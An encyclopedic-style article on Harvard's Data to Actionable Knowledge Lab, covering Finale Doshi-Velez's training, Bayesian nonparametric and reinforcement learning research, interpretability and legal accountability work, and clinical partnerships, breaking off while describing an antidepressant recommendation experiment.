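# The Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab at Harvard: its founding, people and partnerships

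## Doshi-Velez's training at MIT, Cambridge and Harvard Medical School, 2001–2014

The Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab (DtAK Lab) is a machine learning group at Harvard's John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS), led by the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez. Its members develop statistical models and learning algorithms for decisions people make with the help of AI, at first mainly in medicine and later also in personal health and humanitarian negotiation.

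Doshi-Velez's curriculum vitae lists two bachelor's degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), both begun in September 2001 and finished in June 2005, one in physics and one in aerospace engineering with a minor in creative writing. She stayed at MIT for graduate study in computer science and in 2007 completed a master's thesis on dialogue management, the choice of what a machine should say or do next in a spoken exchange with a person. Her doctorate ran from September 2005 to June 2012. Midway through, from October 2007 to August 2009, she took a research master's in engineering at Cambridge under Zoubin Ghahramani, as a Marshall Scholar at Trinity College. The second half of her doctorate drew on the Cambridge work. At MIT her most frequent co-author was Nicholas Roy, with whom she published on spoken dialogue, legged robots and motion patterns as well as on learning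 algorithms.

In a *Fifteen Questions* interview with The Harvard Crimson, Doshi-Velez recalled once wanting to work for NASA on combining information from satellites. She said the mathematics has a lot in common with combining sensor readings from patients. In her view, probability and decisions under uncertainty connect all of it.

### Bayesian nonparametrics and the Indian Buffet Process

The Cambridge thesis is about hidden features, such as the objects in a photograph or the notes in a recording. A program that receives only pixels or sound waves has to infer what the objects or notes are and where each one occurs. A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to these unknowns. It starts with a prior, which sets how plausible each explanation is before any data arrive, and updates it to a posterior as data come in.

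Most feature models require the number of features to be set in advance. In *The Indian Buffet Process*, Doshi-Velez (2009) explains that too few features leave the data unexplained, and too many let the model fit noise. The right number also depends on the amount of data, since a large photo album shows more kinds of object than a few pictures do. Bayesian nonparametric models allow an unlimited number of features. Only finitely many appear in any finite data set, and new ones can appear as the data grow.

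The Indian Buffet Process, which Thomas Griffiths and Ghahramani introduced in 2005, is a prior of this kind. Customers stand for observations, and the dishes on an infinitely long buffet stand for features. The first customer takes a number of dishes drawn from a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with mean α. Customer n takes each previously chosen dish with probability m/n, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then adds a Poisson(α/n) number of new dishes. The choices form a table with one row per observation and one column per feature, with a 1 wherever a customer took a dish and a 0 elsewhere.

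With α = 2, the first customer takes two dishes on average. The second takes each of those with probability 1/2 and adds one new dish on average. The third adds an average of 2/3 of a new dish, so the expected number of different dishes is 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 3.7. Each customer still takes two dishes on average. For the third, that is 2/3 of a new dish plus 4/3 dishes already tried, since the first two customers take four helpings between them on average. For N customers, the expected number of different dishes is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), which grows logarithmically with N. With α = 2, a hundred customers try about 10 different dishes and a hundred thousand try about 24. Because popular dishes attract more takers, a few features occur in many observations and most are rare.

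By 2009, researchers had applied the process to various problems, though mostly with small data sets. Frank Wood and colleagues had used it to study stroke in 2006, treating symptoms as observations and the blocked places in the brain as hidden features. Their model grouped cases roughly by the location of the stroke and separated strokes in the left hemisphere from those in the right. Doshi-Velez, whose main subject became medicine some years later, remarks that the same method would suit a patient whose symptoms come from several diseases.

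### Why inference was slow, and three ways to speed it up

Generating a table from the buffet rule is easy. Inferring the table that best explains a set of data is harder, because N observations and K features allow 2^(NK) possible tables. With 100 observations and 10 features, there are 2^1000.

The usual method was Gibbs sampling, which starts from some table and redraws one cell at a time, given all the others. The order of the customers doesn't affect the probabilities, so the sampler can treat any row as the last customer to arrive. The chance of a 1 is then proportional to m/N times the probability of the data under the resulting table, where m is the number of other observations that have the feature and N is the total number of observations.

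This sampler had two versions. The "uncollapsed" version keeps an explicit guess of what each feature looks like. Changing one row then affects only how well that row fits, so each step takes little computation, but the guessed features and the table tend to constrain each other, and the sampler explores slowly. The "collapsed" version averages over everything the features could look like. It explores better per sweep, but the averaging makes all the observations depend on one another, and the time for a sweep grows with the cube of their number, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. In practice, samplers often stalled beyond a few hundred observations.

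In *Variational Inference for the Indian Buffet Process* (April 2009), Doshi-Velez, Miller and colleagues presented a method that does not use sampling. It puts a probability in each cell where a sampler would put a 0 or a 1, then adjusts these probabilities to bring the approximation as close as possible to the true posterior. The method needs a cap K on the number of features. The thesis bounds the cap's effect on the model's distribution over data. A quarter of the total difference between the distributions with and without the cap is at most 1 − exp(−Nα(α/(1+α))^K), which shrinks exponentially as K rises. For 30 observations and α = 5, a cap of 50 features gives a bound of about 0.016.

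The gains from this method were uneven. On 721 photographs of faces, with five features, it took 163 seconds, compared with 464 for an uncollapsed Gibbs sampler, and predicted held-out pixels far better. With 25 features it still predicted better but took more than three times as long as the sampler. On a small set of speech recordings from ten microphones, it was slower than the sampler and predicted less well. Doshi-Velez attributes this to the number of dimensions, since samplers work well with ten measurements per observation but get stuck with a thousand.

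The accelerated sampler of June 2009 was a clearer success. Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani (2009), in *Accelerated Sampling for the Indian Buffet Process*, worked with a model in which each observation is the sum of its features plus random noise. Their sampler stores a probability distribution over what the features look like, in the form of a mean and a covariance, where the uncollapsed version stores a single guess. To update one observation, it

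1. subtracts that observation's contribution from the stored distribution,
2. redraws the observation's row using what remains, and
3. adds the new contribution back.

The stored distribution contains all the relevant information from the other observations, so the procedure loses nothing by not using them directly. In exact arithmetic, it is equivalent to collapsed sampling, but its running time grows in proportion to N.

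On synthetic data, the accelerated sampler took 1.6 seconds per sweep, compared with 90.3 for the collapsed sampler, and its successive samples were just as independent. Its average error on held-out values was 1.78, compared with 0.71 for the collapsed sampler, so the paper's description of the two as "on par" is slightly too favorable. A sampler with explicit features did much worse, at 4.53. On six further data sets, most of them real, the accelerated sampler always finished its run in under two hours, while the collapsed sampler often failed to complete a single sweep of the larger ones in 150 hours. On brain recordings with 4,400 observations, the accelerated sampler needed 22 seconds per sweep and the collapsed sampler about 31 hours. The recordings also revealed a weakness in the accelerated sampler, whose many small updates build up rounding errors when some dimensions vary far more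 than others.

On the face photographs, the accelerated sampler also reached a better solution than the variational method in less time. The thesis recommends variational inference only where collapsed sampling is impossible, as with very large data sets or models whose averages have no exact formula.

By December, Doshi-Velez, David Knowles, Shakir Mohamed and Ghahramani had spread the accelerated sampler over many processors. In their method, described in *Large Scale Nonparametric Bayesian Inference*, each processor holds a share of the observations and passes on only a compact summary of what its share implies about the features. A root processor combines the summaries and sends the result back. The messages stay small because the number of features grows slowly. Sixteen processors ran 14 times as fast as one on 57,931 slices of a piano recording. The largest test used 100,000 images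 from the photo site Flickr with 1,000 possible tags, while almost all earlier methods for the process had handled fewer than 1,000 observations.

Splitting the work makes the method approximate, because the processors redraw their rows simultaneously, each assuming that the others' rows stay fixed. To measure the effect, Doshi-Velez and colleagues built exact versions that accept or reject each joint move. On 1,000 small test images, the approximate sampler took 179 seconds and the exact ones took between 717 and 1,486, with similar errors on the held-out pixels. The researchers were more cautious about yes-or-no data such as the Flickr tags, where the summaries are themselves approximations and sometimes fit badly.

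Another part of the Cambridge thesis concerns features that tend to occur together, such as a pen and a desk. The standard Indian buffet process treats features as independent, so Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani added a layer of categories that share features. Fitted to development statistics for 155 countries, the model described Canada and Sweden by one feature with high national income and good health scores. It gave the United States the same feature plus another for high private health spending, tuberculosis rates and prison populations. Plain clustering predicted held-out values better than this model did. The added layer produced a description that a person could read, but Doshi-Velez warns that such structures explain the data without being its "true" structure.

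### Hidden states and the MIT dissertation

Back at MIT, Doshi-Velez applied the idea of an unlimited supply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a sequence of actions from the rewards that follow them. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as a treatment for each patient state. Often the situation is hidden. For example, a robot that takes spoken orders has to infer what its user wants from the output of an imperfect speech recogniser.

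The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has hidden states, actions, observations and rewards, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and which observations each state produces. Because the state is hidden, a policy must choose actions based on a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule makes the new belief in state s′ proportional to P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), where b is the old belief and the sum is over all states s.

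If the user is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and the recogniser is right 80 percent of the time, hearing "coffee" once raises the probability that the user wants coffee to 80 percent. Hearing it again raises the probability to about 94 percent if the errors are independent. Asking a second time tries the user's patience but makes a wrong delivery less likely. The central difficulty in a POMDP is weighing actions that bring knowledge against actions that bring reward.

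Someone also has to supply the model. With four actions, ten states require 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 transition probabilities and 20 states require 1,600, in addition to the observation probabilities. Most earlier Bayesian methods learned these probabilities from experience but took the list of states as given. Doshi-Velez dropped that assumption in *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process*, a December 2009 paper whose abstract appears in the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Publications*. The infinite model does not require the number of states. It assumes that the agent will visit more states as it explores, and it explicitly represents only those visited.

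The model keeps the principle that finite experience involves only a finite part of an unlimited supply, but it does not use the buffet rule, because an agent is in one state at a time while a picture can contain many objects. The principle matters for learning from records of decisions when no expert can list the states beforehand. Doshi-Velez demonstrated the model on several standard test problems, which is evidence that the idea works but does not show that it was ready for use.

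Related papers followed on priors over policies in 2010 and infinite dynamic Bayesian networks in 2011. Doshi-Velez's 2012 dissertation is titled *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Domains*.

In a smaller project from 2011, Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani tested the common claim that algorithms learn more slowly than humans by comparing the two on two standard reinforcement learning problems. According to the abstract in the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's list, the result depended heavily on whether the observations meant anything to the human subjects. When they didn't, people often did much worse than classic algorithms. Even when humans and algorithms scored the same, they seemed to follow quite different strategies.

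### The turn to health

None of Doshi-Velez's doctoral work served a particular application, and this began to bother her toward the end. She told The Harvard Crimson that she loved the work but doubted whether she would look back on it with satisfaction at retirement. "I need something that touches real life in a more concrete way," she remembered thinking. She talked to 40 labs in health, education, energy and climate, and development and social good. A postdoctoral position in health happened to fit her methods. By this account, she cared about several fields, and chance had a good deal to do with her choice of medicine.

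Some of her work with Roy also concerned health care. In 2011 they presented a workshop paper that used Bayesian nonparametrics to study changes in the activity of patients with multiple sclerosis, and in July 2012 they and a larger team published a study of WiFi-based location tracking in residential care.

From August 2012 to June 2014, Doshi-Velez was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard Medical School's Center for Biomedical Informatics. According to *Finale Doshi-Velez*, an early Harvard University faculty profile, a fellowship from the National Science Foundation, the US research funder, supported the position. Doshi-Velez describes the work as combining clinical data with expert-curated information to derive "data-driven phenotypes of disease". A phenotype in this sense is a recognisable form that a disease takes in patients, and a data-driven one is based on patterns in their records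 rather than on a definition that doctors have agreed on. As in the Cambridge thesis, the groups or features are unknown at the start and have to be found from the data.

Doshi-Velez's main publication from these years was *Comorbidity Clusters in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, written with Y. Ge and Isaac Kohane and published in *Pediatrics* in January 2014. They used time-series analysis of electronic health records to look for groups of people with autism based on their comorbidities, the conditions they had alongside autism, and the course of those conditions over time. If such groups hold up, they could point to different causes behind a single diagnosis, or help doctors anticipate further problems in a given child.

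The warning in the Cambridge thesis applies to these clusters too, because an algorithm that looks for groups without a known right answer can show that a grouping explains the data but not that the groups are real subtypes. Health records add another difficulty, which Doshi-Velez told The Harvard Crimson is much harder to handle than random noise. One hospital may take a measurement from everyone who comes into the emergency room, while another takes it only from patients whom the doctors suspect of having a certain condition. A missing measurement can then mean that nobody was worried, and a model that treats the gap as random will go wrong.

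Doshi-Velez and Kohane kept working on the subject after the postdoc, and in October 2015 they and others published a study of how common inflammatory bowel disease is among patients with autism. Doshi-Velez had joined the SEAS faculty as an assistant professor in July 2014.

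## The lab's founding and first members, 2014–2018

The DtAK Lab has no known founding document. July 2014 is the natural starting date, because the assistant professorship allowed Doshi-Velez to take on students. That September, WIA Report's *Three Women Join the Faculty of the School of Engineering* (2014) listed Doshi-Velez among five new faculty members at SEAS but did not mention a lab. The earliest known dated use of the name is in *Right for the Right Reasons*, where Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) thanked "the Harvard DTaK group" for discussions.

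The phrase behind the lab's name appears in an early Harvard University faculty profile, which describes Doshi-Velez as "excited about methods to turn data into actionable knowledge". The profile is undated, but it gives the title of assistant professor, which Doshi-Velez held until June 2019. It is probably the earliest statement of the group's purpose. The questions it lists are how to build robust models that combine complex data with other sources of knowledge, how to build models that summarize such data and suggest hypotheses, and how to describe uncertainty to better support decisions. The uncertainty question is still on DtAK's website, almost word for word. Interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand why a model gives its output, is now one of the lab's three main areas, but the early profile doesn't mention it by name.

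### The first students and postdocs

The group began with undergraduates. Doshi-Velez's curriculum vitae lists three for 2015 and five for 2016, and six of the eight wrote theses. One of them, Melih Elibol, was first author of a January 2016 journal article on the courses autism takes, and two other undergraduates, Vincent Nguyen and Amna Hashmi, were co-authors. The article continued the search for subgroups that Doshi-Velez had begun as a postdoc.

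Xide Xia, the first master's student (2015–2016), worked outside medicine, studying how astronomers should choose observations when telescope time is limited. Taylor Killian (2016–2017) worked on hidden-parameter Markov decision processes, which Doshi-Velez and George Konidaris had been developing since 2012. These models treat a family of related tasks as a single task with a few unobserved settings that differ from case to case. For example, two patients may respond differently to the same drug, but a system that has learned from many patients can estimate a new patient's settings from a little data and reuse the rest of what it has learned. Killian applied the idea to differences between patients in a 2016 workshop paper. In 2017, a fuller version was among the roughly 1 percent of papers chosen for a talk at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

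Arjumand Masood, the first PhD student (2015–2019), worked on non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates each row of a table of non-negative numbers as a weighted sum of the same few parts. Often, more than one set of parts fits the table. For example, one patient might have symptom scores of (2, 1) and another (1, 2). The parts could be two diseases with one symptom each, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both patients have in different amounts. They could also be two diseases that each cause both symptoms, (2, 1) and (1, 2), with one disease per patient. Both explanations fit perfectly, but a doctor would draw different conclusions from them. In *Rapid Posterior Exploration in Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Masood and Doshi-Velez (2016) treated inference explicitly as exploration, so that a user could see a range of plausible factorizations. They expected the approach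 to carry over to many other models.

Michael Hughes, the first postdoc (2016–2018), worked on topic models, which describe each record as a mixture of recurring themes. Hughes also required the models to predict an outcome, such as a patient's response to an antidepressant, so that the themes would be useful as well as readable.

Killian and Hughes presented early results at a NIPS workshop on machine learning for health care. Workshop papers often don't count as formal publications, and the field had few venues of its own. In 2016 Doshi-Velez co-founded the Machine Learning for Healthcare conference, which reviews papers and publishes them permanently. She helped organize it every year through 2020 and also became president of its board. In her curriculum vitae, she calls it "the center of the ML for health community".

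### How to test whether a model is interpretable

Interpretability was part of the work early on. In April 2015, Doshi-Velez gave a talk on "Or-of-And" models for interpretable classification, according to Harvard University's events calendar. Such a model is a short list of rules, and it classifies a case as positive if the case meets every condition in at least one rule. A person can read the whole list and object to a rule that makes no sense.

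In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Cleaning up messy data at the intersection of machine learning and healthcare* (2017), Doshi-Velez said that clinicians have to be able to vet a model's suggestions because health data are messy, and that most clinicians are not data experts. In the abstract of a talk that same month, *What Machine Learning Can Do for Healthcare* (2017), Doshi-Velez named interpretability as one of the field's hard methodological problems.

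Researchers had no agreed way to tell whether a model was interpretable. Some concluded that a system must be interpretable because it helped in an application. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few features, and looked for the most accurate model in that class. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that both approaches came down to "you'll know it when you see it". Neither approach could settle whether a model with few features is easier to understand than one whose predictions are explained by a few typical examples. Been Kim had worked with Doshi-Velez on interpretable feature selection in 2015.

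Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability broadly as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They trace the need for explanation to incompleteness, meaning that the formal problem given to the machine leaves out something people care about. Machines that sort mail by postal code don't need to provide explanations, because mistakes have minor consequences or long use has shown that the system works. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which probability theory can handle, as in an estimate of a missile's position. If a clinical system chooses drugs to lower cholesterol and ignores whether patients will take them, no probability in the system reflects the omission, but an explanation gives a doctor a chance to notice it.

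The best-known part of the paper sorts evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real users on real tasks. To test a diagnostic aid, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with it and check whether its explanations help them catch errors. A good baseline is how much explanations from another human help.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses people on simpler tasks. For example, volunteers without medical training see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
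- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. A researcher might show that a new method produces sparser models than its rivals, on the assumption that earlier experiments with people have already shown sparsity to help.

Each level costs less than the one before it and provides weaker evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the evaluation match the claim, so researchers who claim that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task, while those who propose a better algorithm for fitting small decision trees can evaluate it without human participants.

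The third level assumes that properties such as sparsity make explanations more useful. Sparsity is easy to measure, but someone still has to show that it helps, and for which tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose building a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. They would then search the table for hidden factors that make some tasks or methods alike, an approach that resembles the matrix methods Masood was studying. They admit that this would be expensive, since every cell requires a trial in a real application, so they list factors to test first in cheaper experiments, such as how much time the user has and how many units of information an explanation contains.

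The lab took up some of this program. Isaac Lage, a PhD student from 2017, published human evaluations of explanations with Kim, Doshi-Velez and others in 2018 and 2019. Outside the lab, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites the paper, along with work by Zachary Lipton, as an earlier plea for rigor. It describes both as concerned largely with the field's definitions and aims, and concentrates instead on how researchers can do good science in practice. This undersells Doshi-Velez and Kim, who spend more pages on evaluation than on definitions. Still, their levels of evaluation are more useful for choosing what kind of test to run than for learning how to avoid fooling oneself while running it.

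### Right for the Right Reasons

Andrew Ross, a master's student from 2016 to 2018, worked with Hughes and Doshi-Velez on how to fix a model once an explanation reveals that it relies on the wrong thing. Their motivating case came from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who in 2015 described a model for prioritizing pneumonia patients. The model had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk, because patients with asthma did better in the hospital's records. They did better because they received better care, so using the model to decide who gets care would have been dangerous.

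Ross and colleagues used input gradients as explanations. An input gradient measures how much the model's output changes when one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes slightly. A large gradient means that the model is sensitive to that pixel. An expert marks the inputs that should not matter, and training then minimizes

L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

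The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to that class. The last term, also standard, keeps the model's parameters θ small. The middle term is new. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert has marked input j of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to marked inputs. With λ₁ = 1,000, the value in most of the experiments, a gradient of 0.1 on a marked input adds 10 to the loss, and a gradient of 0.01 adds 0.1. The model can still use a marked input if the data strongly support doing so. This is deliberate, because experts also make mistakes.

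One experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The team's small neural network classified 96 percent of the test images correctly. They then made Decoy MNIST by adding a gray square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so the network could identify the digit from the shade alone. In the test images, the shade was random. Training accuracy rose to 99.6 percent and test accuracy fell to 55 percent. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and trained again with the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

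This was possible because gradients are fast to compute, and training has to compute the explanations repeatedly. LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by perturbing the input many times, took about 1.5 seconds per image on a laptop, while computing a gradient took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

The experiment shows that the penalty works when somebody knows which inputs to mark. Ross and colleagues had planted the gray squares themselves, but the hospital in the pneumonia case had no list of false clues. For cases without annotations, they proposed training a model, marking the inputs it relied on most, training another that had to avoid them, and repeating the process until accuracy dropped or the explanations stopped changing. An expert could then choose among the models. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already recovered the lost accuracy, though some later ones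 relied on the squares again. Like Masood's work, the procedure was motivated by the fact that data often support several explanations and a person may have to pick one.

Experts also can't easily mark individual pixels or other inputs that mean little on their own. The usual way of setting λ₁, by checking accuracy on held-out data, can fail if those data contain the same false clue. The paper suggests choosing λ₁ so that the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about equal.

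Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, the evaluation could test the claim about accuracy without human participants, but it did not show whether experts could use the method. Ross and Doshi-Velez later studied robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, in a 2018 paper. They also worked with Weiwei Pan to further develop the search for alternative models.

### Explanation and the law

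While Ross was working on explanations for experts, Doshi-Velez joined lawyers and cognitive scientists to study who is entitled to an explanation. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society hosted their ten-person working group, which met more than a dozen times. In the group's paper, *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (November 2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues start from the fact that explaining decisions takes resources. A doctor who explained every decision to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals ask new doctors to do this but not experienced ones.

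The group found three conditions under which society tends to demand an explanation. First, the decision must affect someone other than the person who made it. An investor who loses a client's money may owe an explanation, while one who loses only their own does not. Second, knowing about an error must be useful, either for compensation or for improving later decisions. Third, there must be some reason to suspect an error, such as a surgeon postponing an operation because of the phase of the moon. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and a grave injury can make up for weak evidence of an error. American law follows these conditions loosely. Judges must explain criminal sentences, but juries need not explain their verdicts, partly because public accountability could push jurors toward popular decisions.

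The group distinguishes explanation from transparency. A court can learn whether race affected a loan decision by changing the applicant's race in the model's input, leaving everything else the same and seeing whether the decision changes. It doesn't need to see the model's inner workings, just as it wouldn't need a map of a banker's neurons, so the company can keep its trade secrets.

The test is not fully conclusive, as the group partly concedes in the paper. A model that never receives a person's gender can still infer it from shopping patterns, and changing a gender field would not reveal this. The group proposes letting designers collect such sensitive information solely to check whether a model is using other data as a hidden substitute for it. Regulators would then have to allow the collection of data they worry about. Timing is another difficulty, because a doctor can answer a new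 question in a lawsuit years later, but an AI system can do so only if its designers stored the right records and trained it on the relevant concepts.

The group recommended holding AI systems, for the present, to roughly the standard of explanation that the law sets for humans. Companies could then not escape scrutiny by handing decisions to a machine, and makers of simple devices such as toasters would not have to build in explanations. The group acknowledged having little data on what explanations would cost, so the recommendation is more a reasonable starting point than a finding. In February 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim had expected EU rules to require explanations by 2018, but the working group noted that the final regulation did so only in very limited contexts. According to Doshi-Velez's curriculum vitae, the work contributed to a 2019 report by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy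 countries, and to advice for Germany's Digital Council.

In *AI Initiative Supporting Prototypes Linking Legal and Technical Interpretability*, Hwang announced that the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative was granting Doshi-Velez's lab $135,000 for a practical test. The lab was to build a prototype that explained credit and bail decisions in legally useful terms, then run a randomized trial of its effect on experts' decisions. This plan moved the lab's work toward real users, in the terms of the 2017 taxonomy.

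DtAK's *Recent Publications* list includes a later study of how judges respond to counterfactual explanations for the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. The study's subject fits the bail half of the plan, though the list doesn't connect it to the grant. Its title opens with the quotation "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?", which points to a problem for the working group's approach. A judge may see no use for an explanation of how the score would differ if the facts were different, even if that explanation fits the theory exactly.

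## Partnerships with hospitals and clinicians, 2015–2026

The lab works with doctors mostly through joint papers. Doshi-Velez's curriculum vitae, from about 2021, also lists secondary affiliations with Brigham and Women's Hospital, Boston Children's Hospital and the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, co-wrote about a dozen of the papers in the curriculum vitae, more than any other doctor, but it lists no affiliation with his hospital.

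The lab has worked with Perlis and Thomas McCoy, also of Massachusetts General, to study which patients stay on an antidepressant, which patients' diagnoses later change to bipolar disorder, and how prescribers react to a model's advice. These projects need hospital records and experts who can say what a good prescription would have been. The lab's most frequent partner in intensive care is the physician Leo Anthony Celi. Researchers in that field can use MIMIC, a free database of patient records, so the lab probably needs doctors there less for access to data than for judging which decisions matter.

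The work on HIV, with the virologist Maurizio Zazzi and the computer scientist Volker Roth, goes back to at least 2016. Patients take HIV drugs for years and the virus can become resistant, so each choice of therapy affects later ones. Sonali Parbhoo's first paper with the group, which won a best paper award at a NIPS workshop, combined two ways of choosing a therapy. A kernel method bases the choice on what worked for similar past patients. Model-based learning estimates how the disease responds to drugs, so it can also be used for a patient who resembles nobody in the records. Later papers with Zazzi and Roth trained neural networks to behave like small decision trees, which a doctor can read. DtAK's publication list also includes a study by Parbhoo, Roth and others on transferring what a model has learned from HIV patients with well-kept records to populations with fewer resources. Parbhoo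 joined the lab as a postdoc in 2019.

### Judging a treatment policy from old records

HIV therapy and intensive care both involve a series of decisions, so they suit reinforcement learning. But a hospital can't use an untested policy to treat patients just to see how well it works. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well the policy would work from records of doctors' own treatment decisions.

Suppose 1,000 patients have similarly low blood pressure. Doctors give 900 of them fluids, and 720 survive. They give the other 100 a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and 85 survive. To estimate survival under a new policy of giving everyone the drug, a standard method weights each patient by the probability of their treatment under that policy, divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. Each patient who received the drug gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and everyone else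 gets 0. The estimate is 85 × 10 / 1,000, or 85 percent, compared with the 80.5 percent who actually survived. One more death among the 100 patients who received the drug would lower the estimate by one percentage point.

The weights multiply when there are several decisions. If the new policy chooses the drug three times in a row, and doctors chose it one time in ten at each step, a patient whose treatment matches the policy gets a weight of 1,000. On average, only one of the 1,000 patients will match. If that patient lived, the estimate is 100 percent, and if not, it is 0. If two patients match and both lived, the formula gives 200 percent. Dividing by the total weight avoids impossible answers, but the estimate still depends on two people.

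The calculation also assumes that the patients who received the drug were otherwise like the rest. If doctors reserve the drug for the sickest patients, it will look worse than it is. Researchers also have to estimate how likely doctors were to make each decision, because records show only what they did.

Several of the lab's papers from 2018 to 2020 addressed these weaknesses. Omer Gottesman, a PhD student, worked with Doshi-Velez, the reinforcement learning researcher Emma Brunskill and others on estimating the doctors' policy and on combining different kinds of model. In 2020, they and Celi proposed highlighting the steps in the records that most influence an estimate, so that doctors could review them. Gottesman, Celi, Doshi-Velez and others had published guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care in *Nature Medicine* in January 2019.

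### Decision points

Another response is to make fewer recommendations. Doshi-Velez told The Harvard Crimson in 2024 that the lab had first looked for patients in very similar conditions who received different treatments. It found only about 15 types of such situations in an intensive-care database. The researchers could show doctors where they and their colleagues disagreed, then compare what happened to patients with each treatment. An early version of the idea, by the undergraduate Kristine Zhang with Celi, Doshi-Velez and others, appeared at a workshop in 2020.

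Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, turned it into an algorithm with a guarantee, which they published at the AISTATS conference in 2025. The algorithm considers a treatment for a given patient state only if

1. the records contain at least N cases of that treatment in that state, and
2. those cases turned out at least as well, on average, as all cases in that state.

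If no treatment meets both conditions, the algorithm returns "defer" and leaves the decision to the doctor. In real hospital data, two patients rarely have the same measurements, so the algorithm counts patients whose measurements are within a set distance as in the same state.

Out of caution, some earlier methods penalized treatments that led to conditions rarely seen in the data. These methods can reject a good treatment even when there are plenty of records of it, because patients who receive it may recover in many different ways, each of them rare. Sharma and colleagues' algorithm can use everything that happened after a treatment to judge it, without needing many examples of each later condition.

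For problems with a finite list of states, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(new) − ρ(doctors) ≥ −(V / (1 − γ)) × √(log(C/δ) / N)

Here ρ is the expected total reward of a policy, V is its highest possible value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. C is the number of state-treatment combinations with at least N records. Earlier bounds depended on the number of all possible combinations, so they weakened as the problem grew, even if doctors used only a few of those combinations. A larger N makes the new policy safer but leaves fewer chances to improve on the doctors.

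The guarantee is better than earlier ones but still too weak to certify a treatment. With N = 50, C = 100 and 95 percent confidence, the square root is about 0.39. If γ is 0.9, the formula allows the new policy to be worse by 3.9 times V, even though no policy can lose more than V. Reducing the allowed loss to a tenth of V would take about 76,000 records of each combination.

The experiments used a simulated grid and a "careless" expert that acted perfectly except in a few places, where it usually chose the worst action. The algorithm did about as well as the other algorithms on average and better in the worst 5 percent of cases. One of the others, SPIBB, also counts records but requires the expert's policy, and it did much worse when it used an estimate of that policy. This matters in medicine, where nobody can write down a doctor's policy as a formula.

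Sharma and colleagues also tested the algorithm on MIMIC records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. With N = 50, it deferred to the doctors more than 95 percent of the time. It was the only method in the comparison with a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. That estimate came from off-policy evaluation, so the result is promising but does not show a benefit to patients.

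Deferring makes the estimate less fragile. Wherever the policy defers, it matches the doctors' decision, so the patient's weight stays the same. In the example with three decisions, a policy that chooses the drug once and defers twice gives matching patients a weight of 10 instead of 1,000, and about 100 patients match instead of one. A physician can also review a few proposed changes much faster than a complete policy. The method can't determine why the doctors disagreed, since two patients with the same measurements may have looked quite different at the bedside.

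### The antidepressant experiment

A short list of recommendations helps only if doctors use it well. In *Effective AI Decision Support*, a talk abstract on work with intensive-care doctors and humanitarian negotiators, Doshi-Velez writes that interpretability assumes both that researchers can show people the relevant parts of a model and that people will use this information to make better choices. The lab had tested the second assumption in psychiatry, with discouraging results.

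Choosing an antidepressant involves a lot of trial and error, and a third of patients have not recovered after trying up to four drugs. For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, including 195 psychiatrists, to choose drugs for hypothetical patients. They recruited the clinicians online over two days in August 2019. Perlis, McCoy, Doshi-Velez and the Harvard computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos were among the researchers.

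Each clinician saw 17 scenarios based on five patient descriptions. Five scenarios had no recommendation and served as the baseline. The other 12 had a recommendation, which was correct in eight and incorrect in four. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the errors, and made them look like the output of a machine learning model. They told the clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, to keep them from forming a general opinion of the recommendations' accuracy.

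Five psychopharmacologists, with an average of 26 years in practice, had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. The most common rating became the drug's score for that patient. A recommendation was correct if the drug scored 1 and incorrect if it scored 0.

The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

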